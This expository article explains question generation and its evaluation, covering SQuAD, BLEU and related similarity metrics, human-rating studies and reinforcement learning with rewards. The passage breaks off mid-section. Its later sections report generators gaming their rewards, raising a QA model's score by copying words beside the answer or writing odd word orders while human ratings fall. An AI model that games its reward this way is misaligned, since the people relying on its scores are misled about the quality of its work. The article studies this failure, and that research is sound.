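# Question-generation scores and the usefulness of generated questions as training data

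## What is question generation, and what are the generated questions for?

Question generation (QG) is the task of writing a question from a passage of text, usually one that a given phrase in the passage answers. Early systems used hand-written rules to turn statements into questions. Since about 2017, researchers have mostly trained neural networks on questions that people wrote, and have compared the networks using automatic scores, most of which measure how closely a generated question matches a human one. Zhang and Bansal (2019), in *Addressing Semantic Drift in Question Generation for Semi-Supervised Question Answering*, built a generator that beat their own baseline on every standard score. But a question-answering (QA) model trained on its questions did only slightly better than one trained on the baseline's questions.

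Such a score is a proxy metric, a measurable number used in place of the quality one cares about. If that quality is how much a QA model learns from the questions, the 2019 result suggests that the score can rise considerably while the amount learned barely changes.

### The task

Question generation is usually answer-aware, meaning that the system receives a passage and an answer and has to write a question that fits both. In a passage from *SQuAD* (Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues, 2016), precipitation is condensed water vapor that "falls under gravity", and it forms as droplets collide with other drops or with ice crystals "within a cloud". For the answer "gravity", a suitable question is "What causes precipitation to fall?", while the answer "within a cloud" needs a question like "Where do water droplets collide with ice crystals to form precipitation?"

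The input must show the generator which phrase is the answer. Zhang and Bansal label each word of the passage as beginning the answer, continuing it or lying outside it. Ushio, Alva-Manchego and Camacho-Collados (2023), in *An Empirical Comparison of LM-based Question and Answer Generation Methods*, put a highlighting marker on each side of the phrase. *Automating Turkish Educational Quiz Generation Using Large Language Models* (2024) calls the task answer-agnostic when the system is given no answer. Ushio and colleagues also study a harder related task, in which the system must produce both the question and the answer.

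*Learning to Ask* (Du, Shao and Cardie, 2017) introduced the first neural model to generate reading-comprehension questions without hand-written rules. The model outscored the best rule-based system, and human judges rated its questions more natural and harder to answer.

Generating a question allows more freedom than answering one. *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* (2017) describes question answering as extractive, because QA systems of this period select a span of words from the passage, and question generation as abstractive, because a question may use words that don't appear in the passage. One answer can also have many good questions, which makes generated questions hard to grade.

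### SQuAD and its two scores

Most of this research uses the Stanford Question Answering Dataset (SQuAD). Rajpurkar and colleagues extracted 23,215 paragraphs from 536 Wikipedia articles and paid crowdworkers (people who do small tasks online) $9 an hour to write up to five questions on each paragraph and highlight the answers. The researchers encouraged workers to use their own words and blocked copying from the paragraph. They collected 107,785 question-answer pairs.

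Other workers then answered the same questions for the development and test portions, which make up a fifth of the articles, giving each question at least three human answers, but nobody collected more questions. A QA system therefore gets credit for matching any of several answers, while a question generator has only one human question to match, called the reference question. In one SQuAD passage, a ruler captures Lhasa in 1518, and the Gelug, a school of Tibetan Buddhism, then gains the right to conduct the new year's prayer. The crowdworker asked when the Gelug gained that right, while one of Zhang and Bansal's generators asked when the ruler captured Lhasa. The answer to both questions is 1518, but only the crowdworker's question is in the dataset.

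The official test questions are not public. Question-generation researchers mostly use a split made by Du and colleagues, which holds back a tenth of the training articles as the test set.

Two numbers grade a QA system on SQuAD, and both ignore punctuation and articles (a, an, the). Exact match (EM) is the percentage of questions on which the system's answer is identical to one of the human answers. If the human answer is "gravity", then "the gravity" counts as a match and "force of gravity" does not. F1 gives partial credit for shared words. It combines precision, the share of the system's words that are also in the human answer, with recall, the share of the human answer's words that the system found:

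$$F1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Suppose the human answer is "monsoon trough" and the system answers "movement of the monsoon trough". Without "the", the system's answer has four words, two of which match, so precision is 0.5. Both words of the human answer appear in the system's answer, so recall is 1. F1 is about 0.67, and EM is 0. If a question has several human answers, the system gets the highest F1 it achieves against any of them. The score for the dataset is the average over all questions.

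Those two phrases come from a real disagreement between crowdworkers. When Rajpurkar and colleagues graded one worker's answers against the others', people scored only 77.0% EM and 86.8% F1 on the test set, mostly because one person included inessential words that another left out. A small difference in EM may therefore reflect where a model starts and stops its answers more than whether it understood the questions.

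*The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021) puts human F1 on SQuAD 1.1 at 91.22 and dates the first system to pass it to September 2018. The dataset is still useful for comparing training data. If the same QA model is trained separately on two sets of questions, the difference between its SQuAD test results is evidence about which set is better for training.

### Who wants the questions

A QA model for a new kind of text may need thousands of training questions, and people must be paid to write them. A generator can instead produce synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model, from any set of documents. Ushio and colleagues used generators to write question-answer pairs for text from Amazon, Wikipedia, the New York Times and Reddit. They then trained a small QA model on the pairs and tested it on human-written questions. The model's average F1 was 54.3 with the best generator's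 pairs and 53.3 with human-written pairs. But the best generator supplied an average of 11,752 training pairs per domain, while people supplied only 3,141. When Ushio and colleagues cut the generated sets to the size of the human sets, none of them beat the human data, which suggests that much of a generator's value comes from the number of pairs it can produce.

Teachers need other things from generated questions. According to *A Novel Approach to Scalable and Automatic Topic-Controlled Question Generation in Education* (2025), answer-agnostic generation has more educational value because it allows more open-ended questions. An open-ended question that suits a classroom could be nearly useless for training a QA model to select a phrase from a text. *Automating Turkish Educational Quiz Generation Using Large Language Models* also treats control over difficulty as crucial. Students may benefit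 from writing questions themselves. *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* cites a 1982 experiment by Singer and Donlan in which students who devised questions before reading did better on comprehension tests afterwards.

Ushio and colleagues list other work that uses generated question-answer pairs to improve information retrieval (finding relevant documents) or to examine what a model has learned.

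### Judging a text and judging its effect

Researchers evaluate generated text in two ways. Intrinsic evaluation measures properties of the text itself, such as its fluency or its similarity to a human-written version. Extrinsic evaluation measures how well a later, or downstream, task goes when it uses the text. *Which course?* (2026) describes a university course on text generation that still teaches the distinction in roughly these terms. *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation* (2020) illustrates it with summaries. An intrinsic test might check whether a summary is fluent and covers the key ideas, while an extrinsic test might check whether it was useful in a search engine.

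*Neural Language Generation* (2020) notes that either a person or another program may perform the downstream task. Training a QA model on generated questions is an example of the latter. *Evaluation of Text Generation* (2020) calls extrinsic evaluation the most meaningful kind, but also expensive and difficult to run, which partly explains why it is rare. *What Are We Measuring in NLG?* (Yang, Feldhus and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,334 papers on text generation from 2020 to 2025 and found automatic metrics in about 95% of them. *NLG Evaluation* (Reiter, 2026) finds very little research that measures the real-world effects of generated text.

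This matters mainly because intrinsic scores may not track extrinsic results, a doubt that predates neural question generation. Belz and Gatt (2008), in *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Evaluation Measures for Referring Expression Generation*, compared 15 systems that describe one object or person so that a reader can pick it out from a group. They scored the descriptions for similarity to human ones and ran two experiments, with 30 participants each, in which people read a description and clicked on the picture it seemed to fit.

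The scores for similarity to human text agreed well with one another but did not predict how fast or how accurately people found the right picture. The only significant correlation was in the opposite direction from the one expected, with people taking longer to read output from systems that did better on one similarity score. Belz and Gatt call the result unambiguous, which is a little strong. With 15 systems, only a correlation above roughly 0.5 reaches significance, so they could have missed a weaker one. The experiments do show that similarity to human text needs checking against the task before anyone relies on it.

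A developer who wants better training data changes a question generator to raise its score. The changed generator then produces questions for new passages, and a QA model trains on them. The QA model's downstream performance is its EM and F1 on a test of human-written questions. Zhang and Bansal called the steps from the new passages onward "QA-based evaluation". The developer sees the generator's score before these steps and has to hope that raising it will also improve downstream performance.

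### How a generator learns to write

Before anyone tunes a generator for a score, it learns by predicting the next word. Take the passage on precipitation, the answer "gravity" and the human question "What causes precipitation to fall?" The model sees the passage, the answer and the word "What", and has to give a high probability to "causes". Then it sees "What causes" and has to predict "precipitation", and so on to the end. For a question with words w₁ to w_T, training lowers the sum

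$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1}, \text{passage}, \text{answer})$$

At each step of training, the model receives the human writer's earlier words, even if it would have written different ones. This is called teacher forcing. When the trained model writes a question of its own, it must continue from the words it has already produced. Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015) called this mismatch "exposure bias" in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*. The model has only been trained to continue correct beginnings, so a wrong word leaves it continuing text unlike what it saw in training, which makes another mistake more likely.

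Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, bound the damage using a result from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. If the model's average error per word is ε when it continues human text, its total error over T words of its own text lies between Tε, if mistakes never compound, and T²ε, if they compound as badly as possible. For a twelve-word question, the range is 12ε to 144ε. In a test with GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on continuations of Wikipedia text up to 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) long, accumulated error grew almost in proportion to the square of the length. The model made 61% more error than it would have without compounding when it always chose the likeliest next word, and 39% more when it sampled words at random according to their probabilities.

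He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, had reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that the field may have overestimated exposure bias. They gave a model either its own text or real Wikipedia text to continue, and compared the continuations. Starting from real text improved the automatic scores by less than 1%, and the advantage barely grew as the starting text lengthened from 20 to 60 words. The model wrote passable text even when they shuffled the words of the starting text.

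The disagreement continues. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) argues that teacher forcing is still a weakness when developers train current language models on examples. *Autoregressive Speech Enhancement via Acoustic Tokens* (2025) accepts that the effect may be small in text but measures a considerable effect in audio.

Neither Arora's team nor He's studied questions. Questions are short, so errors have little room to accumulate, but an odd word can do more harm in a question than in a paragraph because it can change the answer. For example, if a generator given the answer "gravity" starts with "What forms" instead of "What causes", it may well produce "What forms as smaller droplets coalesce?" That is a good question, but its answer is "precipitation", so pairing it with "gravity" makes an incorrect training example.

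Zhang and Bansal found generated questions that did not fit their answers and named the problem "semantic drift". In one example, the passage said that John Locke advocated the separation of powers and Thomas Hobbes opposed it. The answer was Locke, but their baseline model asked who "opposed the principle of enlightenment". They conjectured that teacher forcing was the cause, because a model trained only to predict the next word is not directly trained to make the finished question fit its answer.

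Ranzato and colleagues had already proposed a remedy for text generation in general: having the model write whole sentences during training and rewarding it according to the metric later used to evaluate it. One such metric is BLEU, which counts the word sequences that a text shares with a human reference.

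## What do text-similarity scores measure in a question?

BLEU, ROUGE and METEOR are scores called similarity metrics. Researchers developed them for machine translation and summarization and later applied them to questions. BLEU became the most popular of the three.

Papineni (2002), in *Machine Translation Evaluation*, based BLEU on the idea that the closer a machine translation is to a professional one, the better it is. Human judges are slow and expensive, while a computer can calculate BLEU in seconds, so developers could check every change they made to a system. BLEU's correlation with human judgments was 0.99 for Chinese–English translation and 0.98 for Arabic–English, where 1 is perfect agreement. Because a sentence has many correct translations, BLEU can compare a text with several references at once, but question-generation researchers have usually had only one reference.

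### Working out a BLEU score

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words. Calculating BLEU starts with the precision pₙ, the share of the generated text's n-grams that also appear in the reference, for each n from 1 to 4. An n-gram can match only as many times as it appears in the reference, a limit known as clipping. Without clipping, "the the the the" would have perfect single-word precision against any sentence containing "the".

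BLEU is the geometric mean of the four precisions, multiplied by a brevity penalty BP:

$$\text{BLEU} = BP \times (p_1 \, p_2 \, p_3 \, p_4)^{1/4}, \qquad BP = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

Here c is the length of the generated text and r is the length of the reference. Without the penalty, a system could score well by writing only the few words most likely to match the reference. Researchers call this version BLEU-4 because it uses runs of up to four words, and they usually multiply the score by 100.

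Zhang and Bansal give an example of a good paraphrase. In the passage, a university first offers a master of arts in the 1854–1855 academic year, and the answer is "1854". The human question is "In what year was a master of arts course first offered?" One generated question is "When did the university begin offering a master of arts?", which asks for the same fact in different words.

If the question mark counts as a word, the generated question has 11 words and the reference has 12. The matches are:

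| Words in the run | Runs in the generated question | Matches | Matching runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 | 5 | "a", "master", "of", "arts", "?" |
| 2 | 10 | 3 | "a master", "master of", "of arts" |
| 3 | 9 | 2 | "a master of", "master of arts" |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | "a master of arts" |

The generated question is one word shorter than the reference, so BP is e^(1 − 12/11), or about 0.913. Then

$$\text{BLEU} = 0.913 \times \left(\frac{5}{11} \times \frac{3}{10} \times \frac{2}{9} \times \frac{1}{8}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.227$$

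which is 22.7 out of 100. Zhang and Bansal report 29.58. The difference comes from smoothing, an adjustment that keeps a short text from scoring 0 just because it has no matching four-word run. Adding 1 to the top and bottom of the last three fractions gives 29.58. Ignoring the question mark and leaving out the smoothing gives 23.8. BLEU scores for single sentences are therefore comparable only if researchers split the words and smoothed the counts in the same way. For a whole test set, researchers usually add up the matches across all the questions before dividing, which makes smoothing much less important.

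Another generated paraphrase, "In what year did the university first offer a master of arts?", scores 37.30, largely because it opens with the same three words as the reference. An invented question, "In what year was a master of arts course first cancelled?", differs from the reference by one word and has an unsmoothed BLEU of about 83. But "1854" is the wrong answer to it, so it would be worse training data than either paraphrase.

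ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. For the human question and the "When did" paraphrase, that series is "a master of arts?", which is five words if the question mark counts as one. Precision is 5/11, recall is 5/12, and F1 is about 0.43.

METEOR matches single words, but it also accepts synonyms, paraphrases and words with the same stem, so "offering" can match "offered". It lowers the score if the matching words are scattered or in a different order. Its parameters are tuned for agreement with human judgments, as Nema and Khapra (2018) explain in *Towards a Better Metric for Evaluating Question Generation Systems*.

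### Which words make a question answerable?

Nema and Khapra argued that similarity metrics give too much weight to words that a question can do without. Suppose the intended question is "Who was the director of Titanic?" A reader could understand the fragment "director of Titanic?", but it scores only 36.8 on a version of BLEU that uses runs of up to three words. "Who was the director of?" scores 81.9, even though nobody could answer it without the film's title.

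Nema and Khapra took 1,000 questions from each of three datasets: SQuAD, WikiMovies (questions about films) and VQA (questions about images). They damaged the questions by removing names, other content words, or function words such as "the" and "of", or by changing the question word. Two annotators then rated, from 1 to 5, whether each damaged question contained enough information to be answered.

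On SQuAD, the correlation between BLEU-4 and these ratings was only 0.065, not significantly different from zero. The correlation was 0.165 for ROUGE-L and 0.107 for METEOR. The annotators' ratings correlated at 0.823 with each other, so disagreement between annotators doesn't explain the low figures.

Nema and Khapra proposed a modified score, Q-BLEU:

$$\text{Q-BLEU} = \delta \times \text{Answerability} + (1 - \delta) \times \text{BLEU}$$

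Answerability is an F1 score for the words that the generated question shares with the reference, weighted by word type. Nema and Khapra chose the weights that best fitted 300 of the human ratings. For SQuAD, in the version that uses single-word BLEU, the weights were 0.41 for names, 0.36 for other content words, 0.20 for question words and 0.03 for function words, and δ was 0.66.

Nema and Khapra tested this version on ratings they had not used to choose the weights. Its correlation with those ratings was 0.828 on WikiMovies, compared with 0.179 for single-word BLEU, but only 0.258 on SQuAD, compared with 0.167. Fixed weights probably suit the film questions better because many of them follow the same pattern, such as asking which films a certain actor appeared in, while SQuAD questions vary more. When Nema and Khapra removed "Tesla" from a question about when Tesla began working for a company,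 annotators gave the result 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, but its Q-BLEU was 0.84. When they removed "famous" from "What famous person congratulated him?", annotators still gave the question 0.85, but its Q-BLEU fell to 0.17.

Q-BLEU also depends on the wording of the reference. It gives 79.39 to the master-of-arts paraphrase beginning "In what year" and 47.50 to the one beginning "When did", although QPP, a classifier's estimate of whether a question paraphrases the human one, is nearly the same for both.

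Nema and Khapra also tested whether the scores predict the value of questions as training data. They damaged SQuAD's training questions, trained a QA model on each damaged set, and tested it on the original test questions:

| Damage to the training questions | BLEU-4 | Q-BLEU-4 | QA model's F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 76.5 |
| Removing names | 77.0 | 56.0 | 73.8 |
| Removing function words | 24.2 | 61.0 | 70.4 |
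| Changing the question word | 80.1 | 66.1 | 69.0 |
| Removing other content words | 60.7 | 57.1 | 64.1 |

On SQuAD, neither BLEU-4 nor Q-BLEU-4 ranks the damaged question sets by how well models trained on them perform. The questions without function words have by far the lowest BLEU-4, but they produced a better model than the questions with the highest BLEU-4. The questions without names have the lowest Q-BLEU-4 and produced the best model of the four. Nema and Khapra conclude that Q-BLEU generally follows QA performance better than BLEU does. That is true for films and images, where Q-BLEU ranked the damaged sets perfectly, but not for SQuAD. None of these rankings is strong evidence, because each comparison includes so few sets.

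The way Nema and Khapra collected the ratings may explain the result for names. They hid the passages and images from the annotators, because someone who sees a picture of a cat drinking milk can easily understand "What is the drinking?" But a QA model has the passage and can often work out whom a question is about without the name. The annotators' ratings may therefore exaggerate how much a missing name harms a SQuAD training question. Many SQuAD questions may also have had no name to remove. On WikiMovies, where the model has to find the right entry among 43,000, removing names cut the model's accuracy from 76.5% to 18.0%.

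### When a statement outscores a question

Nguyen, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Reference-based Metrics Disprove Themselves in Question Generation*, tested the metrics without relying on ratings. They reasoned that if another person writes a valid question for the same passage and answer, a good metric should score it above a defective text. They took 96 examples from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two passages, and compared four kinds of text with the original questions:

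- new questions that people wrote under the dataset's usual instructions;
- questions that GPT-3.5, a language model, wrote from only one of the two passages, which made them answerable but too simple;
- statements that GPT-3.5 wrote using as many of the original question's key words as it could;
- random questions from the training set.

They calculated BLEU, ROUGE-L, Q-BLEU and two metrics that use neural networks, BERTScore and BLEURT. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so words with similar meanings can match, while BLEURT was trained to evaluate generated text. The statements had the highest average on all five metrics, even though they were not questions. Their average ROUGE-L was 0.40, compared with 0.34 for the new human questions, 0.26 for the simple questions and 0.10 for the random ones.

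The comparison is a little unfair to the human writers, because GPT-3.5 had a list of words from the original question and they did not. When the writers tried again with the list, their average ROUGE-L rose to 0.53, well above the statements' average. So a proper question can score higher than a statement on these metrics when both writers know words from the original, but knowing those words raised scores more than writing a question did.

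Ordinary question generators can also score well on text similarity without asking a question. Nguyen and colleagues trained BART-base, a small language model, on HotpotQA and found that it often wrote statements. One of these, "'I Will Not Say Goodbye' is a song written by Chuck Cannon and Vicky," had a higher BERTScore than an annotator's valid question, which asked what competition one of the song's writers had won. On average, BART-base scored 14.6 on BLEU and the annotators 14.8. Human raters saw a much larger difference, giving BART-base 2.80 out of 6 and the annotators 5.45.

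When Nguyen and colleagues collected new human questions for 748 SQuAD examples, the questions averaged 12.8 on BLEU, below BART-base's 19.5. BART-base had trained on SQuAD and could learn how its crowdworkers tended to phrase questions, but the new writers had no such training. A generator that scores above 13 is therefore better than a new human writer at matching the original crowdworker's wording, but its questions aren't necessarily better. A generator that varies its questions may lose points for departing from that wording.

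In the same experiment, random questions scored lowest on all five metrics, and on ROUGE-L they were at least 0.16 below every other group. A very low score can therefore be a sign that a generator is writing questions unrelated to the passage or the answer. This was more useful when neural generators were new. In 2018, Nema and Khapra had planned to consider the output of an existing generator, but their evaluators found 200 of its questions too poor for a systematic study. The scores are much less helpful for choosing between two generators that both write relevant questions.

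### Agreement with human ratings

*QGEval* (Fu, Wei and colleagues, 2024) compared metrics with human ratings of generated questions. The questions came from 14 combinations of models and training or prompting methods, and were based on 200 passages, half from SQuAD and half from HotpotQA. Three annotators rated these questions and the original human-written ones, 3,000 in all, from 1 to 3 on seven qualities.

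Two of the qualities matter especially for training data. Answerability is whether the passage answers the question, and answer consistency is whether the intended answer is correct for it. The metrics had these correlations with the ratings:

| Metric | Answerability | Answer consistency |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 0.080 | 0.162 |
| Q-BLEU-4 | 0.113 | 0.198 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.127 | 0.233 |
| BERTScore | 0.131 | 0.231 |
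| METEOR | 0.131 | 0.253 |
| RQUGE | 0.211 | 0.561 |

RQUGE needs no reference question. A QA model answers the generated question, and RQUGE scores how well that answer matches the intended one. It does best here on the quality it was designed to measure. But in the HotpotQA experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, RQUGE gave the overly simple questions a higher average score (0.84) than the valid human questions (0.77), probably because the QA model found them easier to answer.

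All of the correlations in the table are somewhat low because most of the ratings were 3, which left little variation for a metric to predict. The generators' averages show the problem with BLEU more clearly. GPT-4, given no example questions to imitate, had the lowest BLEU-4 of any generator, at 6.7, but its average rating across the seven qualities was 2.918, almost identical to the 2.916 for the human questions. A version of the language model T5 had the highest BLEU-4, at 17.7, but a lower average rating of 2.894.

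Questions with similarly low BLEU scores can also differ in quality. GPT-4 scored 7.8 on BLEU-4 when given example questions to imitate, and the weaker GPT-3.5 scored 7.6 without examples. But GPT-4 was rated 2.77 for answer consistency, compared with 2.16 for GPT-3.5. GPT-3.5 often wrote questions that did not fit the intended answer, while GPT-4 mostly wrote suitable questions in different words from the reference.

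*QUDEVAL* (Wu, Mangla and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar weakness in a more open-ended task, writing the unstated question that a sentence in a news article answers. Linguistics students assessed 2,190 such questions, and the standard similarity metrics estimated their quality poorly.

Researchers can also ask a language model to judge the questions. Fu and colleagues had GPT-4 rate the answerability of 450 questions. Its ratings correlated with human ratings at 0.296, and at 0.356 when it reasoned step by step. RQUGE, the best of the other metrics on this sample, correlated at 0.250.

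Nguyen and colleagues reported much higher agreement on HotpotQA. When GPT-4o followed the same instructions as the human raters, its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with their overall ratings. The researchers' own method, NACo, reached 0.80, and BLEU reached 0.25. NACo has the language model check that the text is a proper question and then answer it step by step. The score depends on that check, on whether the answer matches the intended one, and on whether the number of steps is typical for the dataset.

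The two teams' results are not directly comparable. The questions that Nguyen and colleagues used included many statements and other obvious failures, which are easy to mark down, while most of the questions in QGEval were good. NACo also had an advantage, because the human raters used the same three criteria it measures. Nguyen and colleagues therefore asked people simply to choose the better question in pairs where NACo disagreed with another metric. People agreed with NACo on 15 of 20 pairs when the other metric was RQUGE, but on only 12 of 20 when it was BERTScore, and 12 of 20 could easily be due to chance. Both teams used judge models from 2023 and 2024, so their figures are a poor guide to how well current models would do.

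## What does a generator learn when it is rewarded for its scores?

Teacher forcing trains a generator to predict the next word of a human-written question. In reinforcement learning, the generator writes a whole question, and training then adjusts the generator to raise the question's reward, which can be any score a computer can calculate. Researchers hoped this would teach the generator to continue from its own words and would reward good questions that differ from the human one. The reward usually rises, but human readers have often rated the questions no better than before, and sometimes worse.

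### One training step

Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each of the model's parameters (its adjustable numbers) would change the loss. This doesn't work for BLEU because the score depends on the words the generator picks. A small change in the parameters shifts the words' probabilities but usually leaves the chosen words, and therefore the score, the same.

REINFORCE, an algorithm that Ronald Williams published in 1992, gets around this by working with the average reward over all the questions that the generator might write. If p(q) is the probability of writing question q and r(q) is its reward, the average is the sum of p(q)r(q). Its gradient, the direction of change that raises it fastest, is

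$$\nabla \sum_q p(q)\,r(q) = \sum_q r(q)\,\nabla p(q) = \sum_q p(q)\,r(q)\,\nabla \log p(q)$$

The last expression is also an average, so a program can estimate it from a single sampled question. This estimate uses only the reward's value, which may come from a word-counting formula or another neural network.

Zhang and Bansal first trained their generator with teacher forcing until it stopped improving. For each passage and answer, they then repeated these steps:

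1. The generator writes a question qˢ, drawing each word at random according to its probabilities.
2. The generator writes another question qᵍ, taking the likeliest word every time. This is its greedy output.
3. The program calculates the reward for both questions.
4. Training makes qˢ more likely if it earned more than qᵍ, and less likely if it earned less.

In symbols, the gradient of the loss is

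$$\nabla L_{RL} = -\left(r(q^s) - r(q^g)\right)\nabla \log p(q^s)$$

Suppose the passage is the one about the master of arts. The greedy question is "When did the university begin offering a master of arts?" and the sampled question is "In what year did the university first offer a master of arts?" One of Zhang and Bansal's rewards is 0.18 for the greedy question and 0.34 for the sampled one. The difference is +0.16, so training makes the sampled question a little more likely. If the two questions were swapped, the difference would be −0.16, and training would make the "When did" question less likely, although there is nothing wrong with it.

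The greedy question's reward acts as a baseline. Without it, any sampled question with a positive reward would become more likely, even a poor one, and the gradient estimates would vary widely from sample to sample. Subtracting the baseline does not bias these estimates. The probabilities of all possible questions add up to 1, so the average of ∇ log p(q) is zero, and it remains zero when multiplied by a constant.

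Training on the reward alone made the questions hard to read. Zhang and Bansal therefore mixed in the ordinary next-word loss on human questions, L_ML:

$$L_{mixed} = \gamma L_{RL} + (1 - \gamma) L_{ML}$$

They set γ to 0.99 or 0.97, depending on the reward, which gives the ordinary loss a weight of 1% or 3%. Its influence is larger than that because the reward term contains the difference between two rewards, which may be as small as the 0.16 above. They also made the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, a hundred times smaller than in ordinary training.

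Current systems use a similar method. In *SAGE* (2026), a generator rewrites existing test questions and a second model judges whether each rewrite is valid. The generator produces rewrites in groups, and an algorithm called GRPO compares each rewrite's reward with those of the rest of its group instead of with that of a greedy output. A penalty for moving too far from a reference version of the model serves much the same purpose as the ordinary loss in Zhang and Bansal's method.

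### What the rewards measure

The simplest reward is a similarity metric. Zhang and Bansal tried BLEU-4, METEOR and ROUGE-L as rewards, and each raised their generator's BLEU-4 score from 17.0 to between 17.7 and 17.8. These metrics reward a generator for matching one person's wording, so other researchers looked for rewards that do not need a human-written question.

One such reward is fluency, as a language model measures it. The usual measure is perplexity:

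$$\text{PPL}(q) = 2^{-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log_2 p_{LM}(w_t \mid w_1, \ldots, w_{t-1})}$$

A perplexity of 100 means the words were as hard to predict, on average, as a choice among 100 equally likely words. Low perplexity suggests ordinary phrasing, so the reward is the negative of the perplexity.

Another reward is the F1 between the intended answer and the one that a QA model gives to the generated question.

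Zhang and Bansal's own rewards were question paraphrasing probability (QPP) and question answering probability (QAP). QPP is a classifier's probability that the generated question paraphrases the human one. They trained the classifier on pairs of questions from the website Quora, and it classified 86% of a held-out set correctly. QAP is the probability that a QA model gives to the intended answer a* when it reads the generated question and the passage:

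$$\text{QAP}(q) = p(a^* \mid q, \text{passage})$$

F1 changes only when the QA model selects a different answer, whereas QAP can register a small improvement.

An example about student newspapers shows why Zhang and Bansal wanted both. In 1987, according to the passage, some students believed that a paper called the *Observer* had begun to show a conservative bias, and a liberal paper called *Common Sense* appeared. The human question was "In what year did the student paper Common Sense begin publication?" Two generated questions had these scores, all out of 100:

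| Generated question | BLEU-4 | QPP | QAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| "In what year did Common Sense begin publication?" | 56.29 | 92.28 | 93.94 |
| "When did the Observer begin to show a conservative bias?" | 15.03 | 13.44 | 77.15 |

The question about the *Observer* asks for a different fact, so its BLEU-4 and QPP scores are low. Its answer is still 1987, even if the bias was only some students' opinion, and the question would give a QA model something new to learn from. Only its QAP score is fairly high.

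QAP can also be low for a good question. The two master-of-arts paraphrases have QAPs of only 34 and 18, possibly because the QA model divided its probability between "1854", the intended answer, and "1854–1855".

Zhang and Bansal warned that a generator could raise QAP by copying words from the answer or from the text beside it. QA models of the time relied heavily on matching a question's words to the passage, so a few copied words could lead a model to the right phrase even if they didn't form a question. The ordinary loss discourages such copying, because a generator that drifts toward copied fragments gives human questions a lower probability, which raises the loss. They therefore set γ to 0.97 for QAP and 0.99 for QPP, which gives the ordinary loss three times as much weight when QAP is the reward.

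The generator trained on both rewards did not start producing fragments. When people compared its questions with the baseline's, they preferred its question 160 times and the baseline's 131 times, with 9 ties. If people had no preference, a gap at least this large would still appear about one time in ten. The gain for QA models trained on its questions was also small.

### Higher rewards and worse questions

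Two years earlier, *Machine Comprehension by Text-to-Text Neural Question Generation* described a generator that was prevented from copying the answer and rewarded with a QA model's F1. The QA model's F1 on the generated questions rose from 65.3 to 74.2, above its 70.5 on the human questions. The researchers suspected that the generator had learned to exploit the way the QA model finds answers.

The questions had also become stranger. Their perplexity rose from 175.7 to 300.9, compared with 87.7 for the human questions. The generator often put the question word at the end, as in "the grainger market architecture was listed in 1954 by what?" This word order is close to that of a statement in the passage, which makes the answer easier to locate. The QA model answered that question perfectly, even though the question had a perplexity of 775.

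Rewarding fluency had the opposite effect, lowering perplexity to 155.6 and F1 to 61.1. Combining the two rewards gave a perplexity of 183.1 and an F1 of 70.2. The researchers had no human ratings to show which version was best, because their human evaluation was still under way when they published.

Hosking and Riedel (2019), in *Evaluating Rewards for Question Generation Models*, supplied one. They used the same generator design and the same QA and fluency rewards, and they added a reward from a discriminator, a classifier that they trained to tell generated questions from human ones. The generator earned more when the discriminator gave its question a higher probability of being human. In an "adversarial" version, the discriminator kept training alongside the generator. The automatic scores changed as follows, with lower perplexity being better:

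| Rewards used in training | BLEU-4 | QA F1 | Perplexity | Questions that fooled the discriminator (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluency | −1.9 | −3.7 | −13.4 | +1.5 |
| QA | −4.5 | +3.9 | +226 | +5.4 |
| QA and fluency | −2.6 | +2.0 | −16.3 | +2.9 |
| Discriminator | −1.8 | −2.1 | −9.4 | +2.5 |
| Adversarial discriminator | −2.7 | −2.5 | −1.0 | +10.8 |
| QA, fluency and adversarial discriminator | −2.4 | +1.3 | −6.2 | +10.0 |

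Training with each reward improved the score being rewarded but lowered BLEU-4. The lower BLEU-4 is weak evidence that the questions got worse, since these rewards don't depend on the human question's wording. The rise of 226 in perplexity under the QA reward is stronger evidence.

One passage traces the beliefs of the United Methodist Church to several founders. The intended answer is "John Wesley and Charles Wesley", followed in the passage by "anglicans" in brackets. After training on the QA reward alone, the generator wrote "who in anglicans ?", copying the word beside the answer as Zhang and Bansal feared. Hosking and Riedel had also kept the ordinary loss during reward training, so mixing it in does not always prevent copying. After training on fluency alone, the generator repeated "according to the writings of the church's founders", a phrase to which the language model evidently gave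 a very high probability.

Hosking and Riedel had three workers rate 300 generated questions from 1 to 5. Without reward training, the generator averaged 3.34 for fluency and 3.12 for relevance to the passage and answer. Training with both the QA and fluency rewards lowered these averages to 3.05 and 2.75, although both automatic scores improved. Adding the adversarial discriminator gave 2.89 and 2.82. Human-written questions averaged 4.67 and 4.72. Hosking and Riedel do not report ratings for generators trained on a single reward, so their evidence against using the QA reward alone is its perplexity and examples like the one above.

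Across all the rated questions, both rewards correlated with human ratings, the QA score with relevance (0.439) and the language model's score with fluency (0.355). Low scores were a fairly reliable sign of a terrible question, but high scores did not separate good questions from mediocre ones. These correlations hold only on average, and reward training increases whatever earns a high score, including weaker questions that happen to score well. This is a case of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become less reliable once it is a target.

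### Why some rewards help

Other researchers have had better results. Kumar, Ramakrishnan and Li (2018), in *Putting the Horse Before the Cart*, trained generators on similarity metrics, with and without two extra rewards. One measured how many word sequences the question shared with the source sentence, and the other how well a QA model's answer matched the intended one. Three judges decided whether questions on 100 sentences were grammatical, meaningful and relevant.

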